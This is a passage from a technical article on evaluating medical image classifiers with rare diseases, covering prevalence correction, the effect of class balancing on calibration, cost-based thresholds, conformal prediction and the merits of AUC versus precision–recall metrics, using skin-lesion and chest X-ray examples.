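where $\pi$ is the disease's share of the training data. The first factor is the evidence in the picture. If the disease looks the same in the clinic as in the training data, only the second factor changes, so for a clinic with prevalence $\pi'$ the corrected odds are

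$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives a patient a 90% probability of disease, the odds are 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the ratio of sick to healthy patients is 1 to 99 instead of the 1 to 1 in training, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99 and the probability is 8.3%.

With several classes, the program multiplies each probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old one, then rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose 1% of the lesions that phone users photograph are melanomas, 95% are moles and 1% are dermatofibromas. For the lesion with probabilities of 21% for melanoma, 69% for mole and 10% for dermatofibroma, the correction lowers the probability of melanoma to 1.7%. If 2% of the lesions were melanomas and 94% moles, the corrected probability would be 3.5%. The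 result depends heavily on the prevalence of melanoma, which the developer may know only roughly.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. The researchers calibrated each network at one set of class frequencies, then applied it to test sets with imbalance ratios of up to 10. Temperature scaling, a popular method that divides all logits by one constant, did not fix the resulting errors, because one constant cannot raise some classes and lower others. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the calibration images by the expected class frequencies kept the class-wise error close to zero. This method also worked when the researchers deliberately made the frequency estimates slightly wrong. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

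An imbalance ratio of 10 is mild compared with that of a disease that affects one patient in 100. The correction also fails if the disease looks different where the model is used, because it adjusts only for prevalence. For example, melanomas that people photograph at home may be earlier and fainter than those in HAM10000.

### Balanced training inflates predicted risk

Class weights change the scores in a predictable way. Suppose a share $q$ of all lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas, and each melanoma counts $w$ times as much in the loss as any other lesion. The average loss for these lesions is

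$$-w\,q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

If the loss on positive cases is multiplied by $w$, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when $p/(1-p) = w\,q/(1-q)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $q$ the true one. The network therefore learns odds that are $w$ times too high. Inverse-frequency weights on HAM10000 inflate the odds of dermatofibroma against mole by a factor of 58. In theory, resampling to equal class sizes has the same effect. For a disease with a 1% share, it multiplies the odds by 99, which should give a calibration intercept of −log 99, or about −4.6.

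Simulations agree closely with this prediction. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression on untreated data with logistic regression on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. With a 1% event rate, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower after balancing and near zero without it. Balancing did not improve the AUC.

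They also predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours, 20% of them malignant. At the usual threshold of 50%, the model trained without balancing had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Sensitivity this low leads developers to balance their data. Balancing raised it to about 70%, but so did lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. Balancing therefore did not make the models better at distinguishing malignant tumours from benign ones, and it made them greatly overestimate the risk of cancer.

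Later studies mostly support these findings for other kinds of model. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in simulations and found that no correction for imbalance improved average calibration before recalibration. Recalibrating afterwards did not always correct the miscalibration, but their method adjusted only the intercept, so it could not have changed the slope. Balancing did slightly improve how support vector machines and random forests ranked patients.

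In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested resampling on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and found no systematic gain in AUC. For a neural network that predicted diabetes from survey answers, oversampling changed the AUC from 0.83 to 0.82 and the calibration intercept from −0.09 to −1.71, close to the theoretical value of −1.82 for a 13.9% event rate.

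The type of resampling affects how easily the damage to calibration can be undone. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a small loss of calibration from SMOTE in models built from decision trees, and a large one from undersampling. But correcting for the changed class prior repaired the damage from undersampling and not from SMOTE, because SMOTE's interpolated cases also change the distribution of features within the rare class. Researchers seldom check calibration after resampling. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found no calibration measure in any of its 71 empirical studies.

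Most of this evidence comes from tables of patient data, in which someone has already chosen the variables. A convolutional network learns its own features, and balanced batches can also affect which ones it learns. Buda and colleagues found that oversampling raised the AUC on small colour photographs. However, *Comparison of discrimination and calibration performance of ECG-based machine learning models* reports that undersampling to balance the classes did not raise the AUC of any model, including a convolutional network applied to ECG tracings. A developer therefore has to compare the rankings with and without balancing on held-out images. If balancing improves the ranking, it is worth keeping, but the probabilities then need to be corrected.

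Recalibration can work well on medical images. *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning* describes a network that overestimated the likelihood of abnormality, and a simple recalibration that reduced this error without harming the network's ability to separate patients. However, recalibration may not change which patients are flagged. In *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani found that calibrated probabilities gave significantly better results at a threshold of 50%, but not at a tuned threshold. Most recalibration methods for a single condition keep patients in the same order, so a well-chosen threshold can divide them the same way before and after recalibration.

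### Costs determine the threshold

If the probabilities are right, the best threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is. Let a missed melanoma cost $C_M$ and a false alarm $C_F$. Leaving a lesion with melanoma probability $p$ unflagged has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. Flagging is better when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The lesion in the example falls just below the threshold if 1% of users' lesions are melanomas, and above it if 2% are.

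For a model trained on balanced data and used at 1% prevalence, a corrected probability of 2% corresponds to a raw score of 66%. A developer can correct for prevalence by adjusting either the scores or the threshold, but not both. Keeping the default threshold of 50% on the raw score would flag every patient with a real risk above 1%, as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced training with the default threshold therefore implies a ratio that nobody chose and that changes with the clinic's prevalence.

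The rule extends to several dangerous diagnoses. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and missing a basal cell carcinoma is 10 times as bad, the app should flag a lesion when 50 times the probability of melanoma plus 10 times the probability of basal cell carcinoma exceeds the total probability of the benign diagnoses. A lesion can meet this condition even if neither cancer would justify a flag by itself.

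Comparing losses also shows whether a classifier is worth using. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 50. Among 10,000 lesions with 100 melanomas, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 20 melanomas and raises 990 false alarms, for a total loss of 1,990. Flagging no lesions would give a loss of 5,000, and flagging every lesion would give 9,900. If 1,110 of the lesions are melanomas, the share in HAM10000, the classifier's loss rises to 11,989, while flagging every lesion gives only 8,890. At that prevalence, this operating point is worse than sending every patient to a doctor, and the clinic would need a lower threshold.

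The figure of 50 is a judgement about harm, so clinicians and patients should have a say in it. Depending on the place, a false alarm may mean anything from a short visit to a long journey and an unnecessary operation. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe the same trade-off for treatment, where a threshold of 10% means that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

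### The same scores with new thresholds

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much thresholds matter for rare findings on chest X-rays, using two public datasets and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with about 29 million parameters. VinDr-CXR has 15,000 training images and 1,500 test images, with 15 labels. Its five rarest findings have 56 positive test cases in total, between 3 and 19 each. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 78,946 images and 2,889 positive cases of 13 rare findings.

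The researchers trained the network in five ways. The first used plain cross-entropy, the second asymmetric loss, and the third added effective-number class weights. The fourth, GroupDRO, concentrated on the patient group with the highest loss, and the fifth weighted each combination of finding and patient group. For all five, they set each finding's threshold to the value that gave the best F1 score on validation images.

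The sixth variant reused the fifth variant's scores and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. The new rule maximised sensitivity in the patient group where it was lowest, provided that at least 5% of the flagged cases had the finding.

| Variant | Average precision, rare findings, VinDr | Calibration error, VinDr | Miss rate, rare findings, VinDr | Miss rate, rare findings, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
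| Cross-entropy | 0.484 | 0.012 | 0.665 | 0.859 |
| Asymmetric loss | 0.521 | 0.103 | 0.551 | 0.864 |
| With class weights | 0.485 | 0.137 | 0.614 | 0.851 |
| GroupDRO | 0.564 | 0.044 | 0.540 | 0.888 |
| Finding-and-group weights | 0.558 | 0.056 | 0.471 | 0.866 |
| Same scores, new thresholds | 0.558 | 0.056 | 0.269 | 0.741 |

On VinDr-CXR, the new thresholds reduced the miss rate for rare findings from 0.471 to 0.269 without retraining, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 4 to 35 percentage points. Plain cross-entropy had the lowest calibration error but the highest miss rate. These two results can occur together because well-calibrated probabilities for rare findings are usually low, and a threshold chosen for F1 can leave those findings unflagged.

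Flagged labels for rare findings also rose, from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays, or about 510 more over the whole test set. Most of the benefit came from three findings. Misses fell from 17 to 3 of 19 cases of calcification, from 6 to 0 of 16 cases of interstitial lung disease, and from 9 to 1 of 11 cases of consolidation. That is 28 more cases found, with at least 17 more false alarms for each. This exchange is worthwhile if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 10 times as bad.

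Results for the other two findings, pneumothorax and atelectasis (both forms of lung collapse), seem to have been worse. The overall miss rates cannot be pooled over all 56 cases, because the 32 misses in the first three findings would make the first overall rate at least 57%, higher than reported. If the overall rates are plain averages over the five findings, the average miss rate for pneumothorax and atelectasis rose from about 13% to 55%. Pham and colleagues report little change for pneumothorax, so most of the rise would have come from atelectasis, which has three test cases. A threshold chosen on a few validation cases can easily miss positive cases in the test set.

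A stricter rule, requiring at least 10% of flagged cases to be correct, gave a miss rate of 0.313 with 18.2 flagged labels per 100 X-rays. Relaxing the requirement to 5% more than doubled the number of flagged labels and lowered the miss rate by only another 4.4 percentage points.

On MIMIC-CXR, the new thresholds lowered the miss rate only from 0.866 to 0.741, and flagged labels rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays. The network's average precision on rare findings was 0.067, so its scores separated those patients poorly from the rest, and no threshold can correct that. The same rule helped the other four variants. With plain asymmetric loss, the miss rate fell to 0.731, slightly better than with the more elaborate weights.

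The 10% rule gave a miss rate of 0.811 on MIMIC-CXR with 7.1 flagged labels per 100 X-rays. If all rare findings improved equally, that is about four more flagged labels for each additional case found, and moving to the 5% rule would take nearly 50 more for each. A minimum share of correct flags limits false alarms only on average, so the last flags it admits can be much less worthwhile than the average suggests. A cost-based threshold on calibrated probabilities applies the limit to each case instead.

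### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can also pass a case to a person instead of classifying it. Usually, it classifies a case only when the highest class probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. Developers evaluate this rule with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the classified cases against the share of cases classified.

This rule can be unsafe for rare and dangerous diseases. It would confidently classify a lesion with a 97% probability of being a mole and a 2.5% probability of melanoma as a mole, even though the melanoma probability is above the 2% threshold. The app should therefore apply the melanoma threshold first and then use abstention for the remaining lesions, for instance when a blurred photograph results in similar probabilities for several benign diagnoses.

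*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested abstention on HAM10000 with ResNet-34 and 500 calibration images, which are labelled images kept out of training. The procedure guarantees, with a chosen probability, a minimum accuracy on the answered cases. Rejecting more images raised the guaranteed accuracy up to a point, after which it fell because too few calibration images remained to support it. Such a guarantee covers all answered lesions together, so if 1% of them are melanomas, a guarantee of 98% accuracy is compatible with missing every melanoma.

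A model's advantage in abstention may also not carry over to new data. *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared large chest X-ray models by their risk–coverage curves. Its new models did better than an older type on three public collections, but worse on the company's own data.

### Sets of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of diagnoses, such as "mole or melanoma", and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The developer gives each calibration image a misfit score, for example one minus the network's probability for the correct diagnosis. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is set so that roughly 95% of these images score at or below it. For a new image, the set includes every diagnosis whose misfit score is at or below the threshold.

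The standard guarantee is an average over all patients, so high coverage of common classes can offset low coverage of rare ones. For the HAM10000 networks of Mehrtens and colleagues, the overall guarantee held, but the sets contained the correct diagnosis more often than the target rate for moles and less often for each of the other six classes, including melanoma. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in everyday photographs, where sets with 90% intended coverage contained the right answer for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs.

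Class-conditional conformal prediction gives each class its own threshold, based only on calibration cases of that class. With $n$ cases and a permitted error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest misfit score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 dermatofibromas and an $\alpha$ of 5%, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the worst score of the 19. If the next dermatofibroma comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is worse than all the others is 1 in 20, exactly the permitted 5%.

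With 18 cases, that chance is 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is too high. The formula then sets the cutoff at the 19th score, but there are only 18, so every set must include dermatofibroma to keep the guarantee, whatever the picture shows. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 cases of a class before that class can be excluded from any set.

Nineteen calibration cases are enough to set a threshold that leaves dermatofibroma out of some prediction sets, but that threshold is not dependable. The 95% coverage guarantee is an average over the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. Ding and colleagues give the distribution of actual coverage for one particular sample, which for 19 cases implies a 13.5% chance that the prediction sets will contain the right diagnosis for fewer than 90% of future dermatofibromas. The threshold also depends entirely on the case with the worst score, so one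 mole mislabelled as dermatofibroma could put that diagnosis into almost every set.

The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is true when all of them are drawn at random from one population. Several photographs of one lesion do not count as separate cases. A new camera, or a clinic that sees melanomas at an earlier stage, breaks the assumption. A change in prevalence alone breaks the standard guarantee but not the class-conditional one, which holds for each disease separately.

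Calibration also reduces the number of scarce lesions available for training. Setting aside 19 of HAM10000's 73 dermatofibromas would remove about a quarter of them. One solution is to share information between classes, as Ding and colleagues do by grouping classes with similar misfit scores and giving each group one threshold, but the guarantee then applies to the group rather than to each class in it.

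*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the weights of the network's final layer to predict a threshold for classes with no calibration cases. On ImageNet, this raised coverage of the worst-covered of these classes by 5.8 percentage points. It had no effect on one of two naturally imbalanced collections. The paper also reports that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, even a method with access to the test labels could not show an improvement.

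For the phone classifier, the guarantee matters far more for melanoma than for dermatofibroma, and there are enough melanoma images to set some aside for calibration. A 95% class-conditional guarantee for melanoma is in effect a threshold on the melanoma score, chosen to aim for a miss rate of at most 5%. It does not limit false alarms, so a network that ranks melanomas poorly will include "melanoma" in the prediction sets of many ordinary moles. When Mehrtens and colleagues sorted the seven HAM10000 diagnoses into benign and malignant, most of the sets contained both kinds, which does little to help a doctor decide what to do.

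## Metrics that mislead on imbalanced test sets

Most published studies reduce the counts of correct and incorrect labels on the test images to one or two summary figures. On an imbalanced test set, those figures can look respectable even when the app misses nearly half the melanomas.

### One confusion matrix, several summaries

The counts below are invented, but the row totals match a random fifth of HAM10000. The network's label is simply the most probable diagnosis.

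| True diagnosis | Mole | Melanoma | Benign keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis | Vascular | Dermato-fibroma | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 1,273 | 34 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1,341 | 94.9% |
| Melanoma | 78 | 120 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 223 | 53.8% |
| Benign keratosis | 40 | 18 | 150 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 220 | 68.2% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 8 | 4 | 7 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 103 | 74.8% |
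| Actinic keratosis | 3 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 56.9% |
| Vascular | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 28 | 85.7% |
| Dermatofibroma | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 23 | 47.8% |

Five common summaries of this matrix give quite different impressions:

| Metric | Calculation | This network | Always "mole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels divided by all images | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Weighted F1 | average F1, weighted by class size | 0.839 | 0.537 |
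| Macro F1 | average F1, all classes equal | 0.724 | 0.115 |
| Matthews correlation | correlation between labels and true diagnoses | 0.693 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the seven sensitivities | 68.9% | 14.3% |

F1 for one class is the harmonic mean of its sensitivity and positive predictive value. With several classes, the Matthews correlation coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{cN - \sum_k t_k p_k}{\sqrt{\left(N^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(N^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

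where $N$ is the number of images, $c$ the number of correct labels, $t_k$ the number of images that show class $k$, and $p_k$ the number of images labelled as class $k$.

Moles account for three-quarters of the correct labels, so they dominate both accuracy and weighted F1. The two scores are within a point of each other here, so weighted F1 adds almost no information.

Balanced accuracy and macro F1 remove the effect of class size, but they give dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, the same weight as melanoma, a deadly cancer. Suppose a retrained network recognises the six dermatofibromas that the old one labelled "mole", but labels 50 more melanomas "mole". Sensitivity for melanoma falls from 54% to 31%, yet balanced accuracy rises from 68.9% to 69.4% and macro F1 barely changes, from 0.724 to 0.722. Accuracy and the Matthews coefficient fall to 82.3% and 0.64, but neither drop looks alarming.

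F1 also combines missed cases and false positives, which have different consequences. Dermatofibroma and actinic keratosis have nearly the same F1, 0.61 and 0.62. The network detects fewer than half the dermatofibromas, but 11 of its 13 labels for that class are correct. It detects a larger share of the actinic keratoses, but only 37 of its 54 labels for that class are correct.

All five summaries depend only on the diagonal and the row and column totals, so they do not show which wrong label a lesion got. Suppose five of the melanomas labelled "mole" were instead labelled "basal cell carcinoma", and the five benign keratoses labelled "basal cell carcinoma" were instead labelled "mole". Five more people with melanoma would see a doctor, but every figure in the second table would stay the same.

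Per-class sensitivity shows the weak result for melanoma, but it does not show false alarms or which labels the missed cases received. The network labelled 98 of the 103 missed melanomas as benign. Across melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, it labelled 131 of 391 lesions as benign. Anyone deciding whether to offer the app to patients would probably want to see this combined figure first, but it appears only in the full confusion matrix.

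### Positive predictive value depends on prevalence

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of a disease. The positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and use it on 100,000 people at three levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Sick and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Sick and missed | Positive predictive value |
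|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 10 | 1.8% |

When prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of true alarms falls by a factor of ten, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly everyone is healthy at either prevalence. For half of its alarms to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

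A positive predictive value from a test set is therefore useful only for a clinic with a similar share of disease. In the invented matrix, melanoma makes up 11% of all images, and 120 of the 181 lesions that the network labels "melanoma" are melanomas, or 66%. If melanoma made up 1% of the lesions that phone users photograph, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop to 14%, and F1 for melanoma would drop from 0.59 to 0.22. F1 scores from test sets with different class shares are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

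### Two areas under two curves

Some metrics don't require choosing a threshold because they cover all of them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is called the AUC.

The precision–recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Average precision, the metric used in the CXR-LT competitions, is the usual estimate of the area under this curve. It is the mean of the positive predictive values calculated at each positive case when cases are ranked from highest score to lowest.

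Suppose a network ranks 100 lesions by melanoma score, and the only two melanomas come 2nd and 40th. One benign lesion ranks above the first melanoma and 38 rank above the second. Of the 196 pairs of a melanoma and a benign lesion, 157 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.80. The positive predictive value is 1 in 2 at the first melanoma and 2 in 40 at the second, so the average precision is 0.275. On a large test set, a random ranking has an AUC of about 0.5 and an average precision close to the prevalence.

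### The argument for precision–recall

The usual advice for imbalanced data is to prefer the precision–recall curve to the ROC curve. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% is right in 60% of its positive calls when ten cases are positive, but in only 33% when five are. Its accuracy is 60% both times, and its point on the ROC curve is the same. With many negatives, a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms, and a reader who sees a ROC curve close to the top left corner may not realise this.

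In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) simulate a rare disease for which a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 but an average precision of 0.32. They think the average precision better reflects how useful the classifier would be in cancer screening.

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats this advice, and *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) follows it, selecting the final classifier by the area under the precision–recall curve on validation images because many abnormalities are rare. The choice of metric can therefore affect which network is used on patients, as well as how well it appears to perform.

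### Which ranking mistakes each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the advice. They derive formulas that put the two areas side by side. Draw a positive case at random and use its score $t$ as the threshold. Let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the false positive rate at that threshold and $q(t)$ the share of all cases that it flags. Then

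$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

where AP is the area under the precision–recall curve. Apart from the constant $1-\pi$, which is the same for every network tested on the same data, the only difference is the division by $q(t)$. In the example with 100 lesions, the threshold at the first melanoma flags 2% of the lesions and the threshold at the second flags 40%. Average precision therefore gives the false positive rate at the first threshold 20 times as much weight as the rate at the second.

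Swapping a positive case with a negative one ranked directly above it raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises average precision more when the swap is nearer the top. Moving the first melanoma from 2nd to 1st place raises average precision from 0.275 to 0.525, while moving the second from 40th to 39th raises it by less than 0.001. The AUC rises by 1/196 in both cases.

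Suppose the app advises a doctor's visit for the 39 highest-scoring lesions. The correction at the top changes nothing for patients, since both lesions were flagged anyway, but the one lower down lets the app catch a melanoma it would have missed. McDermott and colleagues conclude that average precision is a poor guide when missed cases do serious harm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend it where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, for instance when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

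The argument against average precision for screening is convincing, but it only partly supports the AUC. By McDermott and colleagues' reasoning, a screening metric should favour corrections at low scores, but the AUC gives all corrections equal credit. For example, moving a melanoma from 90th to 89th place counts as much as any other correction, even though it helps nobody if the app flags only the top 39 lesions.

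### Groups with different prevalence

McDermott and colleagues also prove a fairness result for a model that ranks patients from two groups and is perfectly calibrated for the group with less disease. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the single correction that most raises average precision will almost certainly involve two patients from the other group. A developer who selects networks by average precision may therefore improve the ranking mainly for patients who are already at higher risk.

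They tested this first on artificial scores for two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%. In one experiment with 200 cases per group, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake raised the chosen metric most. In another, with 100 cases per group, they shuffled scores by up to three places and kept the best of 15 shuffles each time. Optimising the AUC improved the rankings of both groups together. Optimising the precision–recall area favoured the group with higher prevalence, and in the shuffling experiment the other group's ranking got worse. At 1% prevalence, 100 cases include about one positive, so the shuffling experiment shows the mechanism but cannot realistically estimate the size of the effect.

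The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models built from decision trees on four public tables of personal data, one from hospital records, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, selecting models by the precision–recall area favoured the higher-prevalence group more strongly than selecting them by AUC did. The rank correlation between the difference in prevalence and the size of this effect was 0.905, but this was based on only eight comparisons. None of the datasets contained images, and trained networks rarely meet the theorem's requirement of perfect calibration.

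The gap is larger than in any of these datasets in HAM10000, where melanomas make up 15% of the Queensland images and 0.6% of those from Vienna's mole-monitoring programme. If the theorem is a reasonable guide to image classifiers, choosing a skin network by average precision would favour better ranking of the Queensland patients' lesions and do less for people with many harmless moles, though no experiment has tested this.

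### Replies and later work

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim they dispute. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, trace the claim to a passing remark in a well-known paper by Davis and Goadrich, who offered an intuition but no experiment.

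Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different skill, each tested on 10,000 cases with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. Over 1,000 repeats, the typical AUC of each classifier was the same at all three ratios, but its precision–recall area changed sharply. At the same point on a ROC curve, the positive predictive value was 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Subtracting the score of a random ranking, or dividing by it, did not make precision–recall areas comparable across ratios, because the effect of imbalance depends on the classifier.

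The AUC measures ranking, and class imbalance does not inflate it. But a classifier can rank well and still raise mostly false alarms when a disease is rare, so Saito and Rehmsmeier's practical concern remains valid. A reader can address it more directly by calculating the positive predictive value at the clinic's own prevalence. Average precision cannot replace that calculation because it reflects the test set's prevalence.

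For users who care mainly about the highest-scoring cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUC that covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 10%. Like the full AUC, it does not depend on prevalence. But a skin app that accepts a specificity of 80% to catch more melanomas has a false positive rate of 20%, which is outside that range. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject partial areas because such cut-offs are not based on the consequences of errors. They also advise against average precision because it ignores true negatives, and recommend the ordinary AUC.

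A ROC curve needs two classes, so with seven diagnoses, developers usually compare each one with all the others and combine the results. According to *Classification performance assessment for imbalanced multiclass data* (2024), averaging the curves with equal weight and pooling all the decisions give very different curves under strong imbalance, and both methods are open to dispute. Even the AUC for a single diagnosis can be misleadingly high. In the invented test set, 69% of the lesions compared with actinic keratosis are moles, which the network seldom confuses with it. The network has the most difficulty distinguishing actinic keratosis from benign keratosis, which makes up only 11% of the comparison.

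### Neither area counts missed patients

The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves summarise a model's ranking over every possible threshold, but only the threshold in use affects patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, although following the model would then mean advising every patient against major surgery.

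Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, show how large the effect can be in clinical data. They used the records of 17,018 COVID-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals to predict which patients would need dialysis. Of these patients, 1,617 (9.5%) had dialysis. The model used tables of clinical measurements, not images.

| Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
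|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.928 | 37.2% | 96.6% | 53.9% |
| 30% | 0.930 | 56.3% | 93.6% | 48.0% |
| 10% | 0.930 | 83.7% | 86.8% | 40.0% |

At the default threshold of 50%, the model misses about 1,015 of the 1,617 patients. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces the number missed to about 264 and adds roughly two false alarms for each additional patient found. The AUC is practically the same in every row. The area under the precision–recall curve would not differ between rows either, because all three rows are points on the same curve.

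Ventura and colleagues conclude that the AUC alone is not enough, and their results support this. They have weaker evidence for their suggestion that the AUC overestimates performance on imbalanced data. They describe the precision–recall curve for dialysis as close to random, but only about 9.5% of alarms from a random ranking would be correct. With this model, 40% of alarms were correct when it found 84% of the patients. The model ranked patients well, and it missed so many mainly because of the 50% threshold.

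They also tried 12 ways of rebalancing the training data. When they used one severe form of undersampling to predict deaths, F1 fell from 0.721 to 0.345 and the AUC from 0.945 to 0.809. They call the fall in AUC modest, but an AUC near 1 is easier to judge by its distance from 1. That distance is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, that the model ranks in the wrong order. It rose from 5.5% to 19.1%, more than threefold.

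### What to ask for in each class

*Metrics Reloaded* contains the most detailed metric recommendations for medical images, which 73 researchers agreed on through workshops and repeated surveys. For classifiers like the skin app, it recommends combining a metric for all classes together, separate metrics for each class, a ranking metric (AUC by default), and a calibration metric if the probabilities matter. Average precision can supplement or replace AUC when the focus is on a rare class and the test set has realistic class frequencies. The paper also recommends publishing the whole confusion matrix if the number of classes is manageable.

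Maier-Hein and colleagues illustrate the need for several metrics with a classifier that finds 10 of 11 sick patients and raises 100 false alarms among 10,100 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, nearly perfect, but its Matthews coefficient is 0.29 because more than 90% of its alarms are false. If every error counts equally, the classifier is also worse than a program that never raises an alarm, since it makes 101 errors and the program makes 11. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that the Matthews coefficient can become unstable when imbalance is extreme, since it depends on the threshold.

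Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest that such a classifier would be fairly useless for breast cancer screening, but that depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, the classifier's total loss is 150, compared with 550 for never raising an alarm. When some confusions are worse than others, they recommend expected cost, which multiplies each cell of the confusion matrix by the harm of that error.

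The invented skin network does badly on expected cost. Suppose labeling a melanoma benign has a cost of 50, labeling a basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis benign has a cost of 10, and labeling a benign lesion dangerous has a cost of 1. Ignoring other mix-ups, the network's total cost is 5,305, compared with 1,612 for using no classifier and referring everyone to a doctor. With these costs and without a lower threshold for melanoma, the network is more than three times as harmful as referring everyone, despite its accuracy of 84.5%.

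Van Calster and colleagues go further and advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient for judging medical models. Their objection is that these measures can reward wrong probabilities. They tested a model for ovarian cancer on 894 women and then recalibrated it, since it had underestimated the risk. Sensitivity at the 10% threshold improved, but summary measures such as accuracy got markedly worse. They recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for sick and healthy patients, and net benefit:

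$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $t$ is the threshold. Before recalibration, the model flagged 414 of 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.443. Treating every tumour as cancer would give 0.428. The model had an AUC of 0.91, yet at this threshold its advantage was equivalent to about 1.4 more cancers found per 100 women, with no extra false alarms.

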